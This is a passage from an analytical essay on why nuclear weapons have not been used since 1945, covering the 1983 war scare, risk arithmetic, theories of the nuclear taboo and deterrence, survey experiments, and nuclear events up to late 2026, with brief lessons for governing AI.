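- Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release channel every hour and believed they would recognise a real order.
- The Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on 9 November, the very day on which the exercise moved to nuclear use.
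- The Politburo spent its next meeting on domestic business.

Miles traces most of the alarming version of the 1983 war scare to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and remembered a telegram that nobody has since found. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), Miles adds that Perroots saw nothing unusual at the time and changed his mind only after learning of Gordievsky's claim.

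The National Security Archive (2025) replies with a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, which described NATO's recent exercises as hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Miles is more convincing on the Soviet leaders' state of mind. Even Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer whom the Archive quotes elsewhere, did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war. But Miles accepts that some air and missile units raised their readiness, and scholars still cannot use the KGB's archives. Able Archer probably did not bring the two sides to the brink of war, though an American counter-alert could have made it much more dangerous.

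Historians can also lose evidence. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its published history of American foreign relations.

### Normal accidents and layered checks

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan generalized from the American incidents. He treated them as "normal accidents", failures that come from how the parts of a complex system interact rather than from a single bad part or careless person. When thousands of components affect one another quickly, designers cannot foresee every combination of faults, and each new safety device is another component that can go wrong. The 1979 alarm fits this description well, since software meant to test the system caused it.

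Sagan also doubted that organisations learn from such events. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he found that defence officials were reluctant to admit their organisations' failings and blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead. He thought the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

The natural reply, found in Brown's letters to Carter, is that a nuclear warning system has several layers, and each time one failed, another caught the mistake. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, all three will miss the same alarm only once in a thousand. On this view, we can learn little about the risk of war from a long list of false alarms, because the list leaves out the checks that were still in place.

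The reply is weakest where it assumes independence. In a crisis the same fear would affect the officer at the screen, the general and the president. If each of them then mistook a false alarm for a real attack half the time, and their errors were otherwise independent, all three would be wrong about one false alarm in eight. A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even ten serious alarms without a disaster would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per alarm.

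Brown's reply best fits the 1979 and 1980 incidents, when separate instruments contradicted the faulty computer, as their designers had intended. It fits B-59 badly. The brigade's only chief of staff happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three, and the blocked stairway was not part of any safety plan.

### The arithmetic of 81 years

The record as a whole can be put to the same kind of test. Let p be the probability of nuclear use in war in any one year. Assume that p never changes and that the years are independent, so that what happens in one does not affect the next. The chance of n years without use is then

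(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent. The record since 1945 therefore does not rule out a risk that high.

To find which risks the record excludes, set the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.6 per cent.

Any higher constant risk would have had less than a one in twenty chance of producing 81 years without nuclear war. The probability that the true risk is lower also depends on what one had reason to believe before looking at the record, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

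| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The record refutes forecasts like C. P. Snow's, which implied a very high risk every year, but it is much less useful for choosing between lower estimates. A clean record is only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as with one of 1 per cent, yet nuclear use in the next century is improbable at the lower risk and more likely than not at the higher. So "it has not happened yet" is a serious objection to treating the record as proof of safety.

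Both assumptions are useful but false. The risk in October 1962 was surely far higher than in an ordinary year, and when risk varies, the calculation limits only its average. Suppose 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and every other year 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through all 81 years without one would still have been about 62 per cent. The years are also not independent. The Cuban crisis led the superpowers to set up the hotline, which probably made later crises safer, and if Schelling was right, each decision not to use the weapons made the next one easier. A change in the number of nuclear rivals could also make the past average a poor guide to the future.

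### Looking back only from histories with survivors

People can study the record only in histories that left somebody alive to study it. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. Let q be the probability that a nuclear war leaves no one to look back. In any year the world avoids war with probability 1 − p, or has a war with survivors with probability p(1 − q). Together these come to 1 − pq, so the chance that survivors find a clean record after n years is

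((1 − p) / (1 − pq))ⁿ.

If every nuclear war killed everyone, q would be 1 and the expression would equal 1 for any p. Anyone alive would always find a clean record and could learn nothing about the risk from it. If every war left survivors, q would be 0 and the earlier formula would hold. At an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, which the simple calculation only just fails to rule out, survivors would find a clean record 74 per cent of the time if nine wars in ten left no observers. If one war in ten left none, they would find it about 7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 5 per cent given by the earlier formula.

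So the effect badly weakens inferences about wars that would cause extinction, but barely affects inferences about small ones. If Truman had dropped one of his nine bombs in Korea, billions of people would have been alive to record it. The absence of such limited uses since 1945 is therefore evidence that leaders were reluctant. Christian Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, likewise thinks the effect is not a strong objection to estimates of nuclear risk, since many nuclear wars would probably not kill everyone. He still compares humanity to the winner of a coin-flipping contest, who has learned little about the coin or his own skill.

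Survivors can also see close calls. If wars of extinction had been likely, most histories with survivors would probably include many near misses, so disputes over how close incidents like Able Archer came to nuclear war matter for estimating the risk as well as for the history.

### Estimates of the annual risk

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged several published estimates and got a 1.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, and 0.38 per cent for a war between the United States and Russia. Ruhl added further estimates to hers, averaged them by a different method and got 0.986 per cent. The two results are close, but they share much of their data, so the second does little to confirm the first. The cryptographer Martin Hellman also estimates around 1 per cent, with a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, based on past crises and on civilisation's survival so far.

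The record is consistent with the lower end of that range, but the upper end, which is a hundred times higher, is hard to reconcile with it. If the risk had been a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been about 1 in 5,000. The upper end could be right for today only if the danger is now well above its historical average.

Ruhl calls all these estimates "deeply flawed", including his own. Forecasters have only one war with nuclear weapons to learn from, and governments try to influence how dangerous their forces appear. A single figure for "nuclear war" also covers everything from one weapon used on a battlefield to the exchange of whole arsenals. Rodriguez puts the annual chance of a war between the United States and Russia, which could be the most destructive kind, at 0.38 per cent, about a third of her total. If that chance stayed constant,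 such a war would have about a 32 per cent chance of happening within a century.

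## 1999 to 2026: taboo, deterrence or self-interest as the explanation

Counting the years without nuclear war gives a rough limit on the risk but does not explain why leaders held back. In 1999 Tannenwald proposed a partly moral explanation in the journal *International Organization*, and political scientists have argued about it ever since. The leaders' reasons matter to anyone who hopes to achieve similar restraint with another technology, because fear of retaliation, concern for reputation and moral revulsion arise under different conditions.

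### The rival explanations

The simplest version of the deterrence account is the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that "a little reasoning" is enough to see that an attack that might bring nuclear retaliation is folly. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) points out that this account combines two causes, the damage retaliation would do and the credibility of the threat. By the earlier formula, p × C > G, if the damage from retaliation (C) would be a thousand times the gain from attacking (G), any probability of retaliation (p) above one in a thousand is enough to deter. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, therefore believed that the mere existence of the weapons deterred attack. Other strategists worried more about p. Critics of Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation said that it left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide,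 so an enemy might not believe the threat.

Against an opponent that cannot retaliate, p is zero and this simple version gives an attacker no reason to hold back. Its defenders reply that the victim may have a nuclear-armed patron. They add that a leader may fear setting a precedent, which scholars call self-deterrence. Let q be the increase in the probability that someone later uses nuclear weapons against the attacker's own country, F the cost of that, and R the damage to the attacker's reputation. The attack is then a bad bargain as long as

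p × C + q × F + R > G.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul explains restraint mainly by q × F and R. His explanation predicts restraint towards a defenceless opponent while the stakes are moderate. If a government faced ruin, G could outweigh everything on the left.

Schelling saw non-use as a convention. Enemies who want to keep a war limited need a stopping place that both can recognise without negotiating, and "no nuclear weapons" is clearer than any limit on their number or size. Each year of non-use makes the line more conspicuous and crossing it more shocking. His account implies that restraint against a defenceless opponent should be stronger now than in 1953. Tannenwald agrees that repetition can turn a convention into an obligation, but she argues that people first had to draw the line and then defend it against officials like Dulles.

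Someone who holds a nuclear taboo in the strict sense does not weigh the gain from a nuclear attack against the costs, so the taboo cannot be counted as one of those costs. If leaders hold such a taboo, they will reject nuclear weapons even where the weapons would be useful and safe to use, and in time officials will stop discussing them. In her 2007 book, Tannenwald points out that Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Argentina had also been willing to attack a nuclear power, perhaps because its leaders expected no nuclear reply.

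Tannenwald calls the taboo a necessary element, alongside deterrence and some luck, but does not claim that it explains most of the record. That position is sensible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because almost any mixture of motives is compatible with it. The political scientist John Mueller thinks that industrial countries were losing interest in major war anyway and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant. Tannenwald replies that nuclear powers went on fighting smaller wars, and that Mueller's theory does not explain why they did not use nuclear weapons in them.

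### The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its troops were in the desert. Tannenwald argues that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful there without killing many civilians. Neither fear of nuclear retaliation nor concern for civilians seems to explain why the United States did not use one.

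American commanders talked as if nuclear weapons were out of the question, and some said civilised states did not use them. In his Arms Control Association review, Burr calls this evidence "strongly suggestive, if not definitive", because other commanders gave practical reasons. They said the weapons did not suit the situation, or that the United States would lose the moral high ground by using them. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "we're not going to let that genie loose", which could express moral horror or only a fear that other countries would follow. Less is known about the civilians who would have made the decision. President Bush, his secretary of state and his defence secretary were all willing to make vague nuclear threats against Iraq.

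The Gulf War does not show whether taboo, deterrence or self-interest explains nuclear restraint, because the coalition won quickly with conventional weapons. A nuclear attack would have gained little, so even a purely self-interested president would have refused it. Vietnam and Afghanistan are harder tests because the superpowers lost, but defeat did not threaten their survival. No war since 1945 has clearly provided the decisive test, in which a nuclear-armed state faces destruction by an enemy that cannot retaliate and has no nuclear patron.

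### What citizens would accept

Researchers have tried to get around this by inventing the missing cases in survey experiments, which give different groups of people different versions of a story and compare their answers. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about using nuclear weapons against al-Qaeda and found only a weak aversion. Willingness to use the weapons rose dramatically when they were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. The people who objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies, which fits Paul's tradition better than a taboo.

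Four years later, Sagan and Valentino (2017) published *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, which reported a July 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans. They wanted to recreate Truman's choice. Respondents read a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship in response to economic sanctions, Congress had declared war, and more than 10,000 American troops had died. The president could march on Tehran, which would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Depending on the version, the air strike was either nuclear and would kill 100,000 or two million civilians, or conventional and would kill 100,000.

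*Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Parker, 2017) reports that 60 per cent of survey respondents approved of a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill two million people. Even more approved of a conventional attack that would kill fewer people, which suggests some aversion either to nuclear weapons or to the larger death toll. Supporters of the nuclear strike tended to believe in retribution, and a large majority of them said that ordinary Iranians shared the blame because they had not overthrown their government. Women were at least as willing as men to approve.

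However, Preble (2017) notes in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that respondents ranked the two-million strike below a ground invasion when asked which they preferred. Some of the 60 per cent were therefore prepared to back a president who chose an option they thought worse. American officials had expected such loyalty in 1950, when NSC-68, a policy paper quoted by Schwartz (2024), predicted that the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. It also predicted that proportionately more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just.

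Support for a nuclear strike also depends on the alternatives offered. In one version, Sagan and Valentino added a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, keep a purely spiritual role and escape prosecution. About 41 per cent then chose the deal and 40 per cent the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Preble sees the 40 per cent as a sign of vengeance, since those respondents preferred mass killing to a modest concession. But the majority for bombing disappeared once people had this other way to end the war.

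Polls about the bombings of 1945 point in the same direction. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of them, and in 2015 only 46 per cent said that they had been right. With a wider set of answers, which Preble reports, support in both years was lower:

| What the United States should have done | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop both bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Use many more bombs before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
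| First demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Use no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

Attitudes to the bombings have clearly changed, but not enough to amount to a taboo. Even in 2015, only about one American in seven thought the United States should not have used the bomb at all.

A 2022 study by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research to France, Britain and Israel. As Goddard and Larkin summarise it, people in those countries also preferred conventional weapons when both kinds would work equally well. They would support a nuclear strike if it was more effective, though less so as civilian deaths rose. The main evidence on the other side comes from Russia, where Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) found that their respondents would not support even a demonstrative explosion in an unpopulated area. Since such an explosion need not kill anyone,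 they seem to have objected to the weapon itself, as the taboo theory predicts.

Other researchers have reached different results by changing what respondents know. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated one of the American experiments with variations on law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly reduced support. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a retrospective from Stanford's security studies centre, acknowledges that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they read in press reports. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran scenario to examine influences on people's preferences, including political identity, punitive attitudes and gender. It concludes that people do not share one general approach to nuclear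 weapons in war, because much depends on the context and the individual, and it warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis.

Scholars disagree about whether such findings disprove a taboo. Harald Müller argues that a taboo allows no exceptions, in which case most Americans do not hold one. Carpenter and Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the prohibition on killing, which many people hold sincerely while making an exception for self-defence. Their comparison is reasonable, but a taboo with exceptions is less reassuring, because leaders are most likely to consider nuclear weapons in an emergency, when they can most easily claim an exception.

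It is also uncertain how well responses to an invented war predict responses to a real one. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios leave out real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino concede that a questionnaire cannot recreate the emotion of 1945, but they think a real war would make the public more willing to use nuclear weapons, so their surveys would understate support. But a real war would also bring protests, frightened allies and open disagreement among experts, and the experiments on information suggest that these could reduce support. The surveys show that public opposition can give way under pressure, but they are much less reliable for predicting how many people would approve in an actual crisis.

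### What officials fear

A president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and doesn't legally need majority public support. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of war games comes closer to such decisions. It used records of Cold War exercises in which members of the American elite had to decide how to respond to simulated crises. According to Goddard and Larkin, Pauly found that the players worried about retaliation and about a reputation for "warmongering". Players may be bolder than they would be in office because nobody dies in a war game, or more careful because colleagues are watching. The results still suggest that the players weighed the consequences, which fits deterrence and Paul's tradition better than a rule that stops people from thinking about nuclear use.

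But a reputation for warmongering is damaging only if other people find nuclear attacks repugnant. In the formula, R is a matter of self-interest, but its size depends on what the public and allied governments believe. Nixon is the clearest example, because he could have lived with nuclear use in Vietnam but expected to be condemned for it. Taboo and self-interest are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, since a leader without scruples may still refrain from nuclear use for decades if enough other people's moral objections would be politically damaging.

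### Norms as arguments

Goddard and Larkin think survey researchers misunderstand what a norm is. Most treat it as a rule whose strength they can measure by seeing how much pressure makes people abandon it. But people usually face several moral claims at once and argue about which should prevail. In 1949, the American navy and air force competed for support in Congress by appealing to the protection of civilians and to retaliation in self-defence. Survey respondents who approve of a nuclear strike often appeal to self-defence too. On this view, they are still reasoning morally, though researchers tend to assume they have abandoned morality for calculation.

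The objection is a good one, since people who answer a survey alone don't hear a bishop, a general and a foreign minister disagree. But the alternative explanation is hard to test, because its supporters can attribute both restraint and the use of nuclear weapons to whichever argument won. The alternative is more useful as a warning about how restraint might end.

Goddard and Larkin apply it to "precision" nuclear weapons, which combine a low yield with accurate guidance. The warhead on an American Minuteman III missile has a yield equivalent to 300,000 tonnes of TNT and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to yield between 300 and 50,000 tonnes and may land within five metres. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, while one with precision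 weapons might kill as few as 700.

Small, precise nuclear weapons weaken restraint if it depends on fear of mass civilian deaths, but they should make no difference if people reject nuclear weapons of any kind. A deterrence theorist who emphasises credibility might even expect more restraint, because an enemy would find a threat to use small weapons easier to believe. Goddard and Larkin add that a government could appeal to the norm of protecting civilians to justify a nuclear attack as the humane choice. They cite drones as a precedent, because officials weakened the norm against assassination by defending targeted killing as accurate self-defence. They also caution that any nuclear weapon would be indiscriminate if it hit a crowded city.

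### Would restraint have arisen without Hiroshima?

None of these theories settles where the aversion to nuclear weapons came from. The hopeful argument about AI depends on the shock of 1945 having been an important cause, and there is some direct evidence that it was. Truman, who had seen reports and photographs of the damage, later said that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that officials had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. That attitude led to civilian control, which kept the bomb separate from ordinary weapons when the air force wanted to fit it into existing plans for bombing cities.

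The victims of radiation also made it possible to compare the bomb with poison gas. Armies had used gas in the First World War but largely avoided it in the Second, and in June 1945 Franck and his colleagues suggested that public opinion might limit the use of the atomic bomb in the same way. American officials feared this comparison when news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, and Groves and the War Department made a sustained effort to play down radiation sickness.

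The United Nations then made the comparison official. The first resolution of its General Assembly, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. Tannenwald thinks this category helped the taboo develop. Dulles was arguing against the category when he tried to present small nuclear weapons as ordinary munitions.

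The argument that Hiroshima did not create the taboo is stronger for the public than for Truman. In 1945 the public attached no particular stigma to the bomb. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, about as many as some estimates for Hiroshima, yet it created no taboo on incendiary bombs. Killing on that scale was evidently not enough to make a weapon taboo, at least when the victims were enemies in a long and brutal war.

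Tannenwald herself gives a large role to later activism. In 1950 about 500 million people signed the communist-led Stockholm appeal to ban the bomb, though the Soviet Union promoted it to discredit American weapons. The broader movement began in 1954, after the hydrogen bomb test at Bikini. By then scientists had found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk products, which gave people far from any war reason to fear for their children. In 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals around the world against nuclear testing. Tannenwald argues that campaigners changed the bomb's image from a very large explosive to something closer to a poison.

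Fear of Soviet retaliation is less likely to be the origin of the taboo, because Tannenwald dates the strategic stalemate between the superpowers to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. But the deliberations over Korea show that the fear predated the stalemate, and it gave governments their own reasons to support a line that protesters had demanded on moral grounds. Without that fear, the United States might not have accepted the treaties that made the line more durable.

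If Japan had surrendered before the bombs were ready, the superpowers would probably still have developed hydrogen bombs and tested them in the open air, causing fallout and protests. But the protesters would not have been joined by survivors of the atomic bombings, who were among the first to act. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima broke occupation rules to hold a rally for the abolition of the bomb. The Soviet Union would also have built an arsenal, perhaps a few years later, since Stalin launched his crash programme only after Hiroshima. By the 1960s, each superpower would have had strong reasons not to attack the other.

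Without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the early 1950s would have been more dangerous. An American president would have gone into Korea with about 300 atomic bombs and no experience of what they did to a city. His diplomats could not have warned him against using them on an Asian people for a second time. He would still have faced a lack of good targets, worried allies and the risk of a wider war, so nuclear use would have been more likely but far from certain. Hiroshima also worked against restraint, because it gave planners an example of a bomb that seemed to have ended a war.

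The most defensible conclusion is that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki strengthened restraint over the following decade and gave later campaigners their most powerful symbol. They did not create a taboo on their own, and restraint between the superpowers after about 1960 probably did not depend on them.

### What could carry over to another technology

Deterrence could apply to any technology that lets one state do great harm to another, provided the victim can identify the attacker and survive to respond. It does not require a prior disaster or any change in what people think is right. But it does not protect against accidents, or against people who do not expect to suffer the consequences.

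Schelling's convention needs a line that everyone can see and repeated occasions when governments could have crossed it and did not. Nuclear weapons suited this well, since an explosion is unmistakable and few leaders could order one. People use AI every day, so a rule against all use is no longer feasible. Governments would have to agree on a narrower line, such as a ban on particular uses or on training systems with more than a set amount of compute. The UN's category of weapons of mass destruction is encouraging, since it shows that officials can agree on a line that the technology does not make obvious. But compliance with a limit on training would be hard to see from outside, and a convention grows stronger only if the parties can tell that others are keeping it.

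A taboo could also form around another technology, but the nuclear example suggests it would take more than one shocking event. The nuclear taboo took years of campaigning, helped by a continuing harm that reached people in their homes. Even so, if the surveys are right, many citizens would make an exception to save their own soldiers' lives.

In Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, commanders often doubted that nuclear weapons would do much good, so leaders gave up little by not using them. This cause of restraint would be especially hard to reproduce. Restraint would be far harder with a technology that earns money and wins wars, because the gain from using it (G in the formula) would be large every day.

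## 2022 to 2026: how well nuclear restraint is holding

In February 2022 Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, invaded Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Since then India and Pakistan have fought each other, and the United States and Israel have twice gone to war with Iran. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has also expired. As of December 2026, no state has used a nuclear weapon in any of these conflicts.

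### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences unlike any in its history. Three days later he publicly put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. American officials saw little sign of unusual activity and left their own forces at normal readiness.

The danger seems to have been greatest that autumn, when Ukrainian troops were driving back the Russian army. On 21 September Putin promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and added, "This is not a bluff." He was about to annex four Ukrainian regions, so he could claim that the threat covered land his army was losing. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that the White House at one point put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent. William Burns, then head of the CIA,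 later confirmed that there had been a genuine risk.

The United States responded mostly with warnings. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke publicly of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and said officials had spelled these out in private. According to Woodward, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that the United States would reconsider every limit it had placed on its own actions in Ukraine. Burns also warned the head of Russian foreign intelligence in November. The US government has never published what it would have done if Russia had used a nuclear weapon. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also spoke out in November against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

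Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether these warnings mattered. Putin may have feared an American conventional attack or the loss of Chinese support, or he may never have intended to use a nuclear weapon. His army also avoided the worst case, being trapped in the city of Kherson, by withdrawing in November. His threats did help him somewhat, since the Biden administration withheld longer-range missiles from Ukraine for many months, partly because it feared escalation.

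In 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) explains that Russia may now treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's backing as a joint attack. It may also use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that gravely threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or its ally Belarus. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region when the change took effect, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded to both with conventional weapons, so its real threshold for nuclear use seems to be higher than its stated one.

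Russia's Oreshnik missile can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A country under attack by such a missile cannot easily tell which kind of warhead it carries.

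### India, Pakistan and Iran

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) calls it the two countries' most significant armed conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, which is good evidence of restraint. But nuclear deterrence had not prevented India's strikes, and a Pakistani commander could have mistaken them for an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces.

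A month later Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States then struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The hardest target was Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The *Guardian* reported that some defence officials doubted it could be destroyed without a tactical nuclear weapon, but that President Trump was not considering using one. If the report is right, Fordow is a better test of restraint than the Gulf War, because a nuclear weapon might have done something that conventional bombs could not. The stakes for the United States were still moderate, so any of the main theories of non-use could explain why it did not use one.

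The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In November, Trump repeated, "We're not going to let Iran have a nuclear weapon," according to The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With 'Joint Declaration of Peace'*. Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its enrichment plants had been under international inspection. The wars may deter other governments from starting a weapons programme. But those governments may also conclude that a country without the bomb is easier to attack, since nobody has bombed nuclear-armed North Korea.

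### The end of New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 1,550 warheads deployed on them. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The two countries had already largely stopped verification. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries stopped exchanging public data on their deployed forces that year.

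Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the two sides to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have lapsed in August. By October there were neither tacit understandings nor talks, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A few Cold War agreements to prevent accidental war remain in force, but they do not limit weapons.

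The American government does not want to limit its arsenal while China is expanding, so it insists that China join any new agreement. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants the talks to take account of British and French weapons too. Agreement among three rivals can be impossible even if all of them are sincere. Suppose the United States wanted at least as many warheads (U) as Russia (R) and China (C) combined, while Russia wanted at least as many as the United States:

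U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U.

Both conditions can hold only if C is zero. No government has stated its demands this starkly, but the example shows why a formula that worked for two superpowers is hard to extend to three.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it, and that they announced no negotiations on reducing weapons. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

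The wording comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 summit, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping prepare the way for the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. A more recent precedent is less encouraging, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued the same sentence on 3 January 2022, less than eight weeks before Putin invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

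### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

NPT members normally hold a conference every five years to review how well the treaty is working. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews.

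Agreement on the draft would have achieved little. Negotiators had cut it from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what they removed or weakened, including passages on a successor to New START and on promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United States had also tried to delete a passage supporting the ban on nuclear tests, but other members saved it.

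The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and it binds its 191 members whether or not a review conference agrees on a final document. The greater danger is that non-nuclear states will lose patience with forgoing nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglect their promise to pursue disarmament.

### Nuclear testing

At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), he said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it, that North Korea and Pakistan were testing too, and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't. Only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

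A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States last carried out an explosive test in 1992. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2026, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing.

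The American government has meanwhile worked on detecting other countries' tests. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) describes the purpose as better detection of small nuclear explosions. The experiment imitated a method of concealment called decoupling:

1. A country digs a large cavity deep underground.
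2. It explodes the device inside the cavity, away from the rock.
3. Less of the energy passes into the rock than in an ordinary underground test, where rock surrounds the device tightly.
4. Distant instruments record a weaker tremor, which is easier to overlook.

*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects this experiment with American allegations that China is testing in this way. American officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020, while China says it observes its testing moratorium. Small underground tests were also the main obstacle to a complete ban in 1963.

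Better detection would make a test ban easier to enforce, but unproven accusations could give the United States a reason to abandon its testing moratorium. The experts in Losey (2025) thought that full American tests would lead other countries to test too, which would help them catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only about 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round.

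### The arsenals

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles. The rest were mostly retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. The table gives each country's usable stockpile, based mainly on Kristensen and Korda's estimates. The American figure comes from The News, a Pakistani newspaper that cites SIPRI, and the British figure is the world total minus the other eight countries' stockpiles.

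| Country | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Broadly stable, with more deployments likely |
| United States | about 3,700 | Broadly stable, with more deployments likely |
| China | about 620 | Growing |
| France | about 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| Britain | about 225 | Growth likely after the government raised its ceiling to 260 |
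| India | about 190 | Growing slightly |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Stable, with growth likely |
| Israel | about 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | about 60 | Growth likely, with material for at least 30 more |

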